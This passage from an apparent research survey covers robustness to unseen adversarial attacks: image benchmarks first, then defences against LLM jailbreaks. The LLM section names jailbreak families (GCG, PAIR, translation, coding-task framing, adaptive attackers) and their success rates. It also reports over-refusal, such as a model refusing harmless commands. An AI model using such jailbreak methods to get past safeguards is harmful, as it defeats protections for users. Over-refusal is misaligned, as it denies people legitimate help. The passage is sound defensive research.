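| L∞, 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L∞, 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
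| L2, 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| L2, 4,800 | 68.3 | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |
| L∞, 16, and L2, 4,800 | 68.4 | 81.5 | 87.9 | 50.9 |

Raising the L∞ training budget from 4 to 32 raised the L∞ score by 16 points but lowered mean UAR by more than 10. Testing only on L∞ noise would have made the larger budget look better. Lower clean accuracy doesn't explain the drop in mean UAR, since L2 training at the largest budget had even lower clean accuracy but a mean UAR of 50.5.

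L2 training raised mean UAR from 14.0 to 50.7 and improved the score on every held-out attack except fog. Adding L∞ attacks doubled the computation and raised the best mean UAR only to 50.9. Networks trained directly on one of the held-out attacks scored above 80 on it, and often above 90, so L2 and L∞ training still fall well short of training on the attack itself.

### Nineteen attacks and UA2

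A 2023 revision of the paper, with Maximilian Kaufmann as first author, rebuilt the benchmark. In it, Kang and colleagues describe nineteen attacks that all work the same way. Each has a differentiable function A that turns an image x and some hidden variables δ into an altered image:

$$x_{\text{adv}}=A(x,\delta),\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\varepsilon$$

PGD then adjusts δ instead of the pixels. In the wood attack, for example, A overlays concentric rings on the image, and δ controls the sine waves that produce them.

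Eight core attacks determine the score. Four are versions of the earlier JPEG, elastic, snow and Gabor attacks, and the others are:

- Wood.
- Glitch, which greys out the image, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the colour channels within each bar.
- Kaleidoscope, which overlays coloured polygons and adjusts their colours and borders.
- Pixel, which lowers the resolution by a different amount in each block of the image.

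The other eleven attacks, which include fog and motion blur, are for tuning defences and for fuller tests.

The new score, Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy (UA2), is the plain average of a network's accuracies under the eight core attacks. Each attack has a low, a medium and a high budget, and the main results use the medium one. UA2 is easier to compute than mean UAR, but it doesn't correct for some attacks being harder than others, and each score covers only one budget.

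Gradient search is essential to these attacks. In one comparison, a random search with 1,000 tries per image left accuracy at 74.1%, while gradient search reduced it to 7.2%.

Kang and colleagues also checked that people could still recognise the attacked images. Four people labelled each image by choosing from a list, and their majority answer was right for 95.4% of clean images and, by the paper's figure, 91.2% of attacked ones. Glitch was the exception, at 80.2%, with another 16.0% of its images rated corrupted or ambiguous. People could therefore still recognise most of the attacked images, but their accuracy can't be compared directly with a network's, because the network has to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

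The next table gives ImageNet results. UA2 covers all eight core attacks, and the last four columns show half of them.

| Network | Clean | L∞, 4/255 | UA2 | JPEG | Elastic | Kaleidoscope | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| ResNet-50, L∞-trained | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 | 6.9 | 11.8 | 0.7 | 15.6 |
| ResNet-50, L2-trained | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 | 39.7 | 11.9 | 0.3 | 15.4 |
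| ViT-base, L∞-trained | 76.8 | 57.1 | 25.8 | 52.6 | 26.3 | 8.1 | 27.1 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 0.0 | 39.1 | 16.1 | 4.0 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 | 14.3 | 42.6 | 46.2 | 14.2 |

Kang and colleagues again recommend L2 training over L∞ training, but here the whole difference comes from the JPEG attack. On the other seven attacks, the L2-trained ResNet-50 averages 10.2% and the L∞-trained one 10.4%. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with a huge set of generated images also scored about the same, with 51.2% for L2 and 51.5% for L∞.

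A model can also have a higher average accuracy than another and still fail completely against one attack. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a modern convolutional network, has nearly twice the UA2 of the L∞-trained ResNet-50, but it misclassifies every image under the JPEG attack. An attacker free to choose among the eight attacks would always succeed, so the model's union accuracy is zero.

### Unseen robustness without adversarial training

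The last two networks in the table had no adversarial training, and DINOv2 has the highest UA2 of the six. One table in the paper lists DINOv2 with 27.7% accuracy under L∞ noise and a UA2 of 27.2%, while another lists 15.3% accuracy and a UA2 of 27.7%. The second table is right, because the eight core accuracies average 27.7% and an appendix repeats the 15.3%.

Even the correct figures may be too high. DINOv2's accuracy under PGD fell only from 16.7% to 14.4% as the L∞ budget grew from 2/255 to 8/255, which is a warning sign of gradient masking. When Kang and colleagues switched to two of the attacks in AutoAttack, DINOv2's accuracy at 4/255 fell from 15.3% to 0.0%, while the L∞-trained ResNet-50's fell only from 38.9% to 33.8%. The eight core attacks also rely on PGD, so stronger versions of them might lower DINOv2's UA2.

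ConvNeXt-V2-large is a cleaner example because PGD already reduces its L∞ accuracy to zero, which at least shows that PGD can find attacks that fool the network. Self-supervised pretraining, in which a network first learns from unlabeled images, may partly explain its UA2. ConvNeXt-V2 adds such pretraining and a new normalization layer to the original ConvNeXt. Among networks with 198 million parameters, ConvNeXt-V2 has a UA2 of 19.1% and the original ConvNeXt has 10.6%.

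Data augmentation helps too, but how much depends on the benchmark. In the earlier version, AugMix raised a ResNet-50's mean UAR from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its clean accuracy. Pretraining a larger network on about a billion images raised mean UAR from 13.4 to 19.0. The JPEG score stayed at 1.8 with AugMix and rose only from 1.8 to 1.9 with the extra images. On UA2, AugMix raised a ResNet-50's score only from 1.6% to 3.5%. One likely reason for the difference is that mean UAR includes small budgets, at which networks without adversarial training still classify many images correctly.

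The attack's search matters even more than the budget. Kang and colleagues ran the core attacks with random settings and then with optimized ones:

| ResNet-50 training | Random settings | Optimized (UA2) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.2 | 1.6 |
| AugMix | 59.1 | 3.5 |
| L∞ | 40.6 | 10.0 |
| L2 | 43.2 | 13.9 |

Adversarially trained networks rank lowest when the changes are random and highest when an attacker chooses them. The order of the four networks in the random column is much the same as on ImageNet-C, so someone who used random corruptions to choose networks for resisting attacks would choose the wrong ones.

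Combining augmentation with adversarial training worked better than either alone. On CIFAR-10, PixMix alone, which blends training images with patterned pictures such as fractals, gave 15.0% UA2, and L∞ training alone at 4/255 gave 37.3%. Together they gave 45.1%, and clean accuracy was two points higher than with L∞ training alone. The network trained only with PixMix was smaller, which makes its score less comparable, but the comparison between the combination and L∞ training alone is fair.

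Two other reported gains look smaller on inspection:

- **Learned noise.** The method of Madaan and colleagues reached 51.1% UA2 on CIFAR-10. The paper's text compares this with 21.4% for an L2-trained network, but an L∞-trained network in the same table has 39.8%. Extra training data may explain much of the remaining gap. The clean accuracy, 88.9%, matches a version of the method that used additional images, and plain Lp training with generated images also reached about 51%.
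- **Perceptual adversarial training.** PAT scored 26.2% on ImageNet-100. The text gives 22.6% for the best Lp-trained network, while the table gives 25.0%. Adding the variation penalty of Dai and colleagues raised PAT to 29.5% but lowered clean accuracy from 75.0% to 69.4%.

### Competitiveness and stability

*MultiRobustBench* tests CIFAR-10 networks on nine attack types at 20 budgets each, which makes 181 settings including clean images. The types are L1, L2 and L∞ noise, StAdv and elastic warps, recolouring, two kinds of JPEG-space attack, and LPIPS-bounded attacks.

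Its main measure, the competitiveness ratio (CR), resembles UAR. For each setting P, it compares a network's accuracy with that of ResNet-18 networks trained on P:

$$\mathrm{CR}(P)=100\times\frac{\mathrm{acc}(P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}$$

One leaderboard ranks networks by their average CR and the other by their lowest CR. UAR adds up the accuracies before dividing, while CR divides at each budget separately. Over the same six elastic budgets, the example network with a UAR of 53.4 would have an average CR of about 44 and a lowest CR of zero.

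CR divides by the reference accuracy at each budget, which gives the hardest settings more influence. At the largest JPEG budget in Kang and colleagues' table, the reference accuracy is only 1.1%. A network with 2.2% accuracy there would get a CR of 200 for that setting, but the extra 1.1 points would hardly change its UAR.

None of the 16 networks in the 2023 study had trained on all nine attack types. The learned-noise method with extra training data had the best average CR, 67.76. A network trained only on L2 noise with a million synthetic images came second at 65.44, so training on three norms brought little advantage over training on one.

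Ranked by lowest CR, PAT with the variation penalty came first, with just 3.30. The reference accuracy can't exceed 100%, so that network classified at most 3.3% of images correctly in its worst setting. A classifier that gave every CIFAR-10 image the same label would be right 10% of the time under any attack, so it would score at least 10 and outrank every network on the leaderboard.

Even the lowest CR reflects only one attack applied to all the images, so it isn't a full worst case. A network could have a respectable lowest CR but a much lower union accuracy.

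Warps were the hardest attacks to resist. A network trained on L∞ noise with synthetic images had the highest average CR on elastic warps, 38.48, and PAT had the highest on StAdv, 50.35.

The benchmark also reports a stability constant, meant to show whether accuracy drops suddenly between attacks of similar difficulty. It measures difficulty by the error of the reference networks. The constant is the largest value of

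$$\frac{|\mathrm{acc}(P_1)-\mathrm{acc}(P_2)|}{|s(P_1)-s(P_2)|}$$

where P₁ is a setting the network trained on, P₂ is any other setting, s is the difficulty, and the two difficulties differ by at most three points. Suppose a network's accuracy is 60% on one attack and 20% on another. If the difficulties differ by two points, the ratio is 20, but if they differ by 0.02 points, it is 2,000. Near-ties in difficulty can therefore dominate the result, and most of the published constants in the top three places are in the hundreds or thousands. The MultiRobustBench website advises using the constant only to compare defences with the same training threat model.

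In further tests with PAT, longer training raised the average CR but lowered the worst-case CR, because robustness to elastic warps declined. Using a million synthetic training images raised the average to 69.14 and left the worst case about the same. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally did better than the larger ResNet-50 and ResNet-101.

### Comparisons across many networks

*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) combines six unforeseen threat models with 23 shifts in the images themselves, such as a change of dataset. Across 706 robust networks, robustness on the original data and threat model predicted robustness after many of these shifts, and the relationship was roughly linear.

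From that relationship, Li and colleagues predicted that existing methods were unlikely to reach high robustness under such shifts. They also found that extra data, data augmentation, newer architectures and certain regularizers can do better than the trend, and they report much higher robustness to unforeseen attacks without losing much robustness to the original attack.

Despite this correlation, improving L∞ robustness does not always help against other attacks. In Kang and colleagues' tests, mean UAR fell as the L∞ training budget grew beyond 8, even though the L∞ score rose. A trend across networks that differ in data and architecture may not hold across networks that differ only in training budget.

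The most recent of these broad comparisons, *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), fine-tuned each of its 40 pretrained networks against L∞ noise with two training losses and three fine-tuning procedures.

The study counts 23 perturbation types, but most of them are not separate threat models. Twelve are the four AutoAttack attacks under each of three norms, and the other eleven are common corruptions. One of the three norms is L∞ with the same budget used in training, so the only unseen attacks are L1 attacks with a budget of 75 and L2 attacks with a budget of 2.

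The best combination was ConvNeXt-base, pretrained on the 22,000-class version of ImageNet and fully fine-tuned for 50 epochs with TRADES. Its accuracies over six datasets and five test conditions (clean images, the three norms and corruptions) add up to 19.79, an average of 66%. With standard adversarial training instead of TRADES, the same network averaged 53%.

The study also ranked the 80 combinations of network and loss for each dataset and condition, and added up the points each combination earned for its places. The best combination came about fourth on average. This ranking penalizes uneven results more than a sum of accuracies does, since a very high accuracy in one test can't make up for many low places.

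Larger networks did better here, unlike in the PAT tests of *MultiRobustBench*. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the 2025 networks started from extensive pretraining and their scores measure more than robustness to unseen attacks.

On two of the datasets, the best networks exceeded 80% accuracy in all five conditions. These robust accuracies are probably higher than a standard AutoAttack test would give, because the test applied only one of the four attacks to each image, in rotation.

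### When held-out attacks become known

A benchmark's attacks stay unseen only as long as designers don't train on them. The code for Kang and colleagues' nineteen attacks is public, and the methods described in the last section for updating trained models already train on wood-grain patterns and Gabor noise, two of the kinds of attack that the 2023 benchmark reserves for testing. One can still compute a UA2 for a network trained this way, but the score no longer measures robustness to unforeseen attacks.

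Designers can also adapt to a benchmark without training on its attacks. If a team tries 20 settings of a regularizer and keeps the one with the best UA2, the test attacks have influenced the defence. Kang and colleagues set aside the eleven extra attacks for this kind of tuning, but readers can't tell from the score whether a team tuned only on those.

*MultiRobustBench* lists the share of its settings that each defence trained on, which helps readers spot direct overlap. PAT's share is 11.6% (21 of 181 settings), made up of clean images and the 20 LPIPS budgets. This counts every StAdv and L∞ setting as unseen, even though they overlap with the LPIPS set.

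Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, invite outside researchers to submit attacks designed for particular defences, because new defences might become too closely adapted to AutoAttack's fixed procedure. The MultiRobustBench site accepts new attacks and defences, but in December 2025 it still listed the original nine attack types and covered only CIFAR-10.

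## Unseen attacks on adversarially trained language models

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers look for prompts, called jailbreaks, that get an answer anyway. Developers can also train a model on known jailbreaks, but as with images, the resulting robustness may not carry over to new ones.

### What changes when the input is text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attacker can't change a token by 1%, so PGD doesn't apply directly. GCG, a common attack, uses gradients to guide a search over strings of tokens. R2D2, an early method that trained on GCG attacks, needed 2,570 passes through the model for each training example.

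There is also no useful measure of distance between texts. Translating a request changes every word but keeps the meaning, and adding the single word "not" can reverse it. Researchers therefore group jailbreaks into families, such as optimized strings, rewrites by another language model, translations, and requests presented as coding tasks. An unseen attack is usually one from a family left out of training, which is the loose sense of the term. The strict sense used by Dai and colleagues is hard to apply because no one has defined the sets it requires.

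An attack succeeds if the model's answer is harmful. Another language model usually judges whether it is. The figures below are mostly attack success rates, so lower is better. A model that refuses everything would score zero, so researchers also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests a model refuses. Over-refusal corresponds to the loss of clean accuracy in image models.

Researchers describe the goal in two ways. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) treats a jailbreak as a failure of invariance, because rewording a request changes the response even though the intent stays the same, which is close to the image setting. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue that the model should avoid harmful output whatever the prompt. An attack then doesn't have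 to start from a particular request, and it becomes hard to distinguish a new attack from new data. For example, a paraphrase of a training request could count as either.

### Training on perturbed embeddings and activations

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, avoid the search over tokens. A model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), perturbs those numbers with ten gradient steps. For a harmful request x with a safe answer y_s and a harmful answer y_h, the attack and the training loss are

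$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ \log p_\theta(y_h\mid x+\delta)$$

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y_s\mid x+\delta^*)+\log p_\theta(y_h\mid x+\delta^*)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{benign}}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here δᵢ is the change to token i's embedding, and ε is 5% to 10% of the average embedding's length. The first two terms of the loss make the safe answer more likely and the harmful one less likely under attack. The last term trains the model to keep answering ordinary requests. One weight update took 3.2 seconds, compared with 1,568 seconds for R2D2.

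Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the activations deeper in the network instead. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) attack four evenly spaced layers at once, each with its own L2 budget, to push the model towards a specific harmful answer. They reason that deeper layers represent more abstract features, so one perturbation there might correspond to many different texts.

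In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) found that different attacks work by suppressing the same internal direction, which they call the refusal feature. This gives a more specific reason to expect adversarial training to generalize to unseen attacks. Their method, ReFAT, removes that direction during training, so the model has to learn to refuse without it.

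The closest image counterpart is perceptual adversarial training, which also replaces many perturbation types with one broad set. People can check that labels still hold by looking at the images in a perceptual set, but a perturbed activation may not correspond to any text they could read. The CAT set also excludes all attacks that add tokens, because it only contains perturbations of tokens already in the prompt. Robustness to optimized strings appended to a request is therefore generalization to attacks outside the set.

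### Results on attack families left out

CAT did transfer to other families of attack. On Zephyr-7B, PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the request, succeeded 10% of the time after CAT and 40% after R2D2. On two other models, PAIR still succeeded often after CAT. CAPO, a variant of CAT, reduced the success rate of all three main attacks to zero on the small model Phi-3-mini, but the test had only 40 requests, so the true rate could still be 7%. Fine-tuning another model with CAPO but without the perturbations did not make it more robust.

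Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. Their p-value of 0.0075 implies that they computed the correlation from only four models.

Sheshadri and colleagues combined LAT with embedding perturbations and tested Llama-3-8B on five attacks that its training had not included:

| Training | PAIR | Prefilled answer | AutoPrompt | GCG | Many examples with GCG |
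|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.9 | 48.8 | 15.1 | 19.7 | 16.5 |
| Refusal training | 14.3 | 13.5 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| With embedding attacks and LAT | 3.3 | 6.8 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

Ordinary refusal training, without perturbations, produced most of the gain, though it made the PAIR attack succeed more often. LAT lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 63.8% to 61.3%. The attack success rates may be too high, since a manual check suggested that in some cases most of the answers graded as harmful were not harmful.

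### Where internal perturbations fall short

Hu and colleagues argue that CAT and LAT search thoroughly around each training request but train on too few requests. A rephrased or translated request can lie far from all of them. Their own method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), uses a diffusion language model to write many natural-sounding prompts for each harmful request, and then applies CAT to those prompts. They tested Llama-3-8B on 100 harmful requests:

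| Training | GCG | PAIR | Random variations | Diffusion-written prompts | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| LAT | 9 | 15 | 0 | 94 | 94 |
| MixAT-GCG | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 |
| DAT without perturbations | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 |

The last column also counts direct requests and is analogous to 100% minus union accuracy. CAT looks nearly perfect only when the test excludes diffusion-written prompts. *MixAT* (2025), which trains on rewritten prompts as well as continuous perturbations, had reported that its robustness generalized to a wide range of attacks.

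DAT's lead on diffusion-written prompts is weak evidence of robustness to unseen attacks, because its training prompts come from the same generation method. DAT and CAT perform about equally on the other three attacks in the table. The evidence for wider transfer is better on a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, where DAT lowered the success rate of GCG to 5%, PAIR to 0% and random variations to 2%, compared with 9%, 14% and 11% for CAT.

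Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, instead blame narrow perturbations. LAT's perturbations push the model towards one fixed harmful answer, so they keep producing the same kind of failure. Their method adds many directions to an early layer and measures how each one shifts a deeper layer. It chooses directions that maximize the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the matrix of shifts. This favours shifts that are large and differ from one another. For example, two shifts of length 1 have a nuclear norm of 1.41 if they point the same way and 2 if they are at right angles.

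These are some of their results on Llama-3-8B. The attack columns show the average harmfulness of the answers on a scale from 0 to 100, and the last column shows the percentage of harmless requests refused.

| Training | GCG | Translation | Coding tasks | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29.8 | 10.0 | 22.3 | 10.0 |
| LAT | 4.5 | 4.2 | 19.2 | 38.4 |
| ReFAT | 5.7 | 4.6 | 18.7 | 29.9 |
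| DAT | 3.3 | 4.1 | 19.0 | 27.4 |
| Target-free | 2.2 | 3.5 | 8.3 | 19.5 |

The older methods, including ReFAT, transfer well to translated requests but hardly at all to coding tasks. ReFAT's result would be surprising if every attack worked by suppressing one direction. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-7B, the 64 most varied directions worked as well as all 512, which suggests that variety matters more than number. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that adding a vector to the activations still explores only the neighbourhood of each training prompt. *Adversary-Aware DPO* (2025) suggests that in models that also take images, training on latent perturbations may overfit to particular patterns in the activations.

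Attackers that adapt to the defence can succeed more often than fixed tests suggest. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* trains one model to discover new jailbreak strategies, and the first version of this attacker succeeded 57% of the time against a LAT-trained model. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a new attacker against each defended model. On held-out requests to the defended Qwen3-1.7B, fixed templates succeeded 2.4% of the time and the adaptive attacker 14%. Neither succeeded against the larger Qwen3-8B with the defence, while the adaptive attacker succeeded 100% of the time without it.

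### Training on combinations of known tactics

The other main approach widens the training prompts themselves. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) collected about 5,700 distinct jailbreak tactics from real chat logs. A language model then combined two to seven random tactics at a time to disguise harmful requests, and filters removed results that had lost the harmful intent. The researchers also made harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on general instructions plus different parts of this data:

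| Safety data added | Jailbreaks made the same way | Jailbreaks from another source | Harmless lookalikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 66.0 | 0.8 |
| Direct requests, harmful and harmless | 57.5 | 43.7 | 1.2 |
| Harmful requests only, direct and disguised | 0.2 | 36.7 | 54.4 |
| All four kinds | 1.7 | 14.0 | 1.6 |

The first column mostly measures robustness to known tactics. The second column is better evidence of transfer, and attacks in it still succeeded 14% of the time. Adding harmless examples cut over-refusal from 54.4% to 1.6% and more than halved the success rate of the jailbreaks from another source, perhaps because the model could no longer rely on how a prompt looked and had to learn what made it harmful.

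Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, offer a reason why combinations might prepare a model for attacks that don't exist yet. They propose that new jailbreaks are mostly recombinations of skills from earlier ones. To test this, they extracted skills from 32 attack papers published over two years and compressed them into a small dictionary of basic skills. In the usual form of dictionary learning, a vector z is approximated by

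$$z\approx\sum_j a_j d_j,\qquad\text{with most } a_j=0$$

where the d's are the dictionary entries. If z ≈ 0.7d₃ + 0.4d₁₂, for example, two skills account for most of that vector.

Dabas and colleagues found that a few earlier skills could explain unseen attacks well, and that the explanations improved as the dictionary covered more skills. The improvement alone is weak evidence, because adding entries to a dictionary can never make the best approximation worse. The small number of skills needed is more informative. But a model trained on the old skills may still not resist a new attack, even if those skills explain it well.

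Their training method, adversarial skill compositional training (ASCoT), addresses this by training on varied combinations of the basic skills instead of on individual attacks. They report substantially better robustness to unseen attacks, including multi-turn jailbreaks, with low over-refusal. They also conclude that the range of skills covered matters as well as the amount of data.

Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, tested a version of that last claim. They took 1,494 jailbreak prompts from 32 papers and recorded the activations each prompt produced in Mistral-7B. In a two-dimensional projection of these activations, prompts from different families overlapped heavily. The projection may have caused some of that overlap, since even 25 dimensions kept only 73% of the variation.

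They then fine-tuned the model on a small number of these prompts, chosen either at random or to spread out as far as possible in activation space. The table shows how many of 2,000 prompts from the skill-composed test set of Dabas and colleagues the model explicitly refused:

| Training jailbreaks | Random choice | Spread out |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 169 | 174 |
| 80 | 660 | 690 |
| 100 | 905 | 940 |

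Spreading the prompts out helped slightly at every size, while doubling their number raised refusals more than fivefold. More prompts also cover more skills, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of coverage from that of quantity.

*AttentionSwitch* (2026), a defence that adjusts selected attention heads, rejected 96.4% of attacks on average when trained only on plain harmful requests, and 96.6% when trained on three jailbreak families. This is further evidence that jailbreak families have much in common. Robustness to Lp noise can be far more specific to the training attack, as the poor transfer from L∞ to L1 shows. A defence with a high average can still perform poorly against one family of attacks, as LAT does on coding tasks.

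Composite training on images also trains on combinations of changes, but it searches for the most damaging settings of each change. *WildTeaming at Scale* samples its combinations of tactics at random, which makes it closer to data augmentation. Image changes have exact formulas and limits, whereas a language model has to write each combination of tactics and may not preserve the original request.

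### Over-refusal

Sheshadri and colleagues found almost no over-refusal after LAT, with Llama-3-8B answering 99.8% of harmless requests. Chen and colleagues trained their own LAT version of the same base model and found that refusals rose from 10.0% to 38.4% on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that sound close to harmful ones. Sheshadri and colleagues' harmless requests matched harmful ones only in style, which probably made their test easier. The target-free method's lower figure may also understate its over-refusal, because its training included other harmless prompts from OR-Bench.

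Hu and colleagues found a similar drop in compliance on XSTest, another set of harmless requests that can sound dangerous. Llama-3-8B complied with 66.0% of them originally, 46.4% after either CAT or DAT, and 44.4% after LAT.

Xhonneux and colleagues traced some refusals to the style of the training data. Most of the harmful training requests were commands, and the R2D2 model learned to refuse commands, including "Tell me a story". It still answered harmful requests worded in another style. Standard knowledge tests did not reveal the problem because they left out the formatting that marks a prompt as part of a chat, and the model refused far less without it.

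To reduce refusals of requests that only seem harmful, *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) adjusts the model's activations at test time without changing its trained weights. It reports markedly fewer refusals with no loss of general ability.

Defences also need to be compared at similar levels of over-refusal, just as image defences do at similar clean accuracy. Hu and colleagues did this by varying the training settings, and DAT was more robust than CAT and MixAT at every level of compliance they compared. The attack again used prompts written by a diffusion model, the family of prompts DAT trains on.
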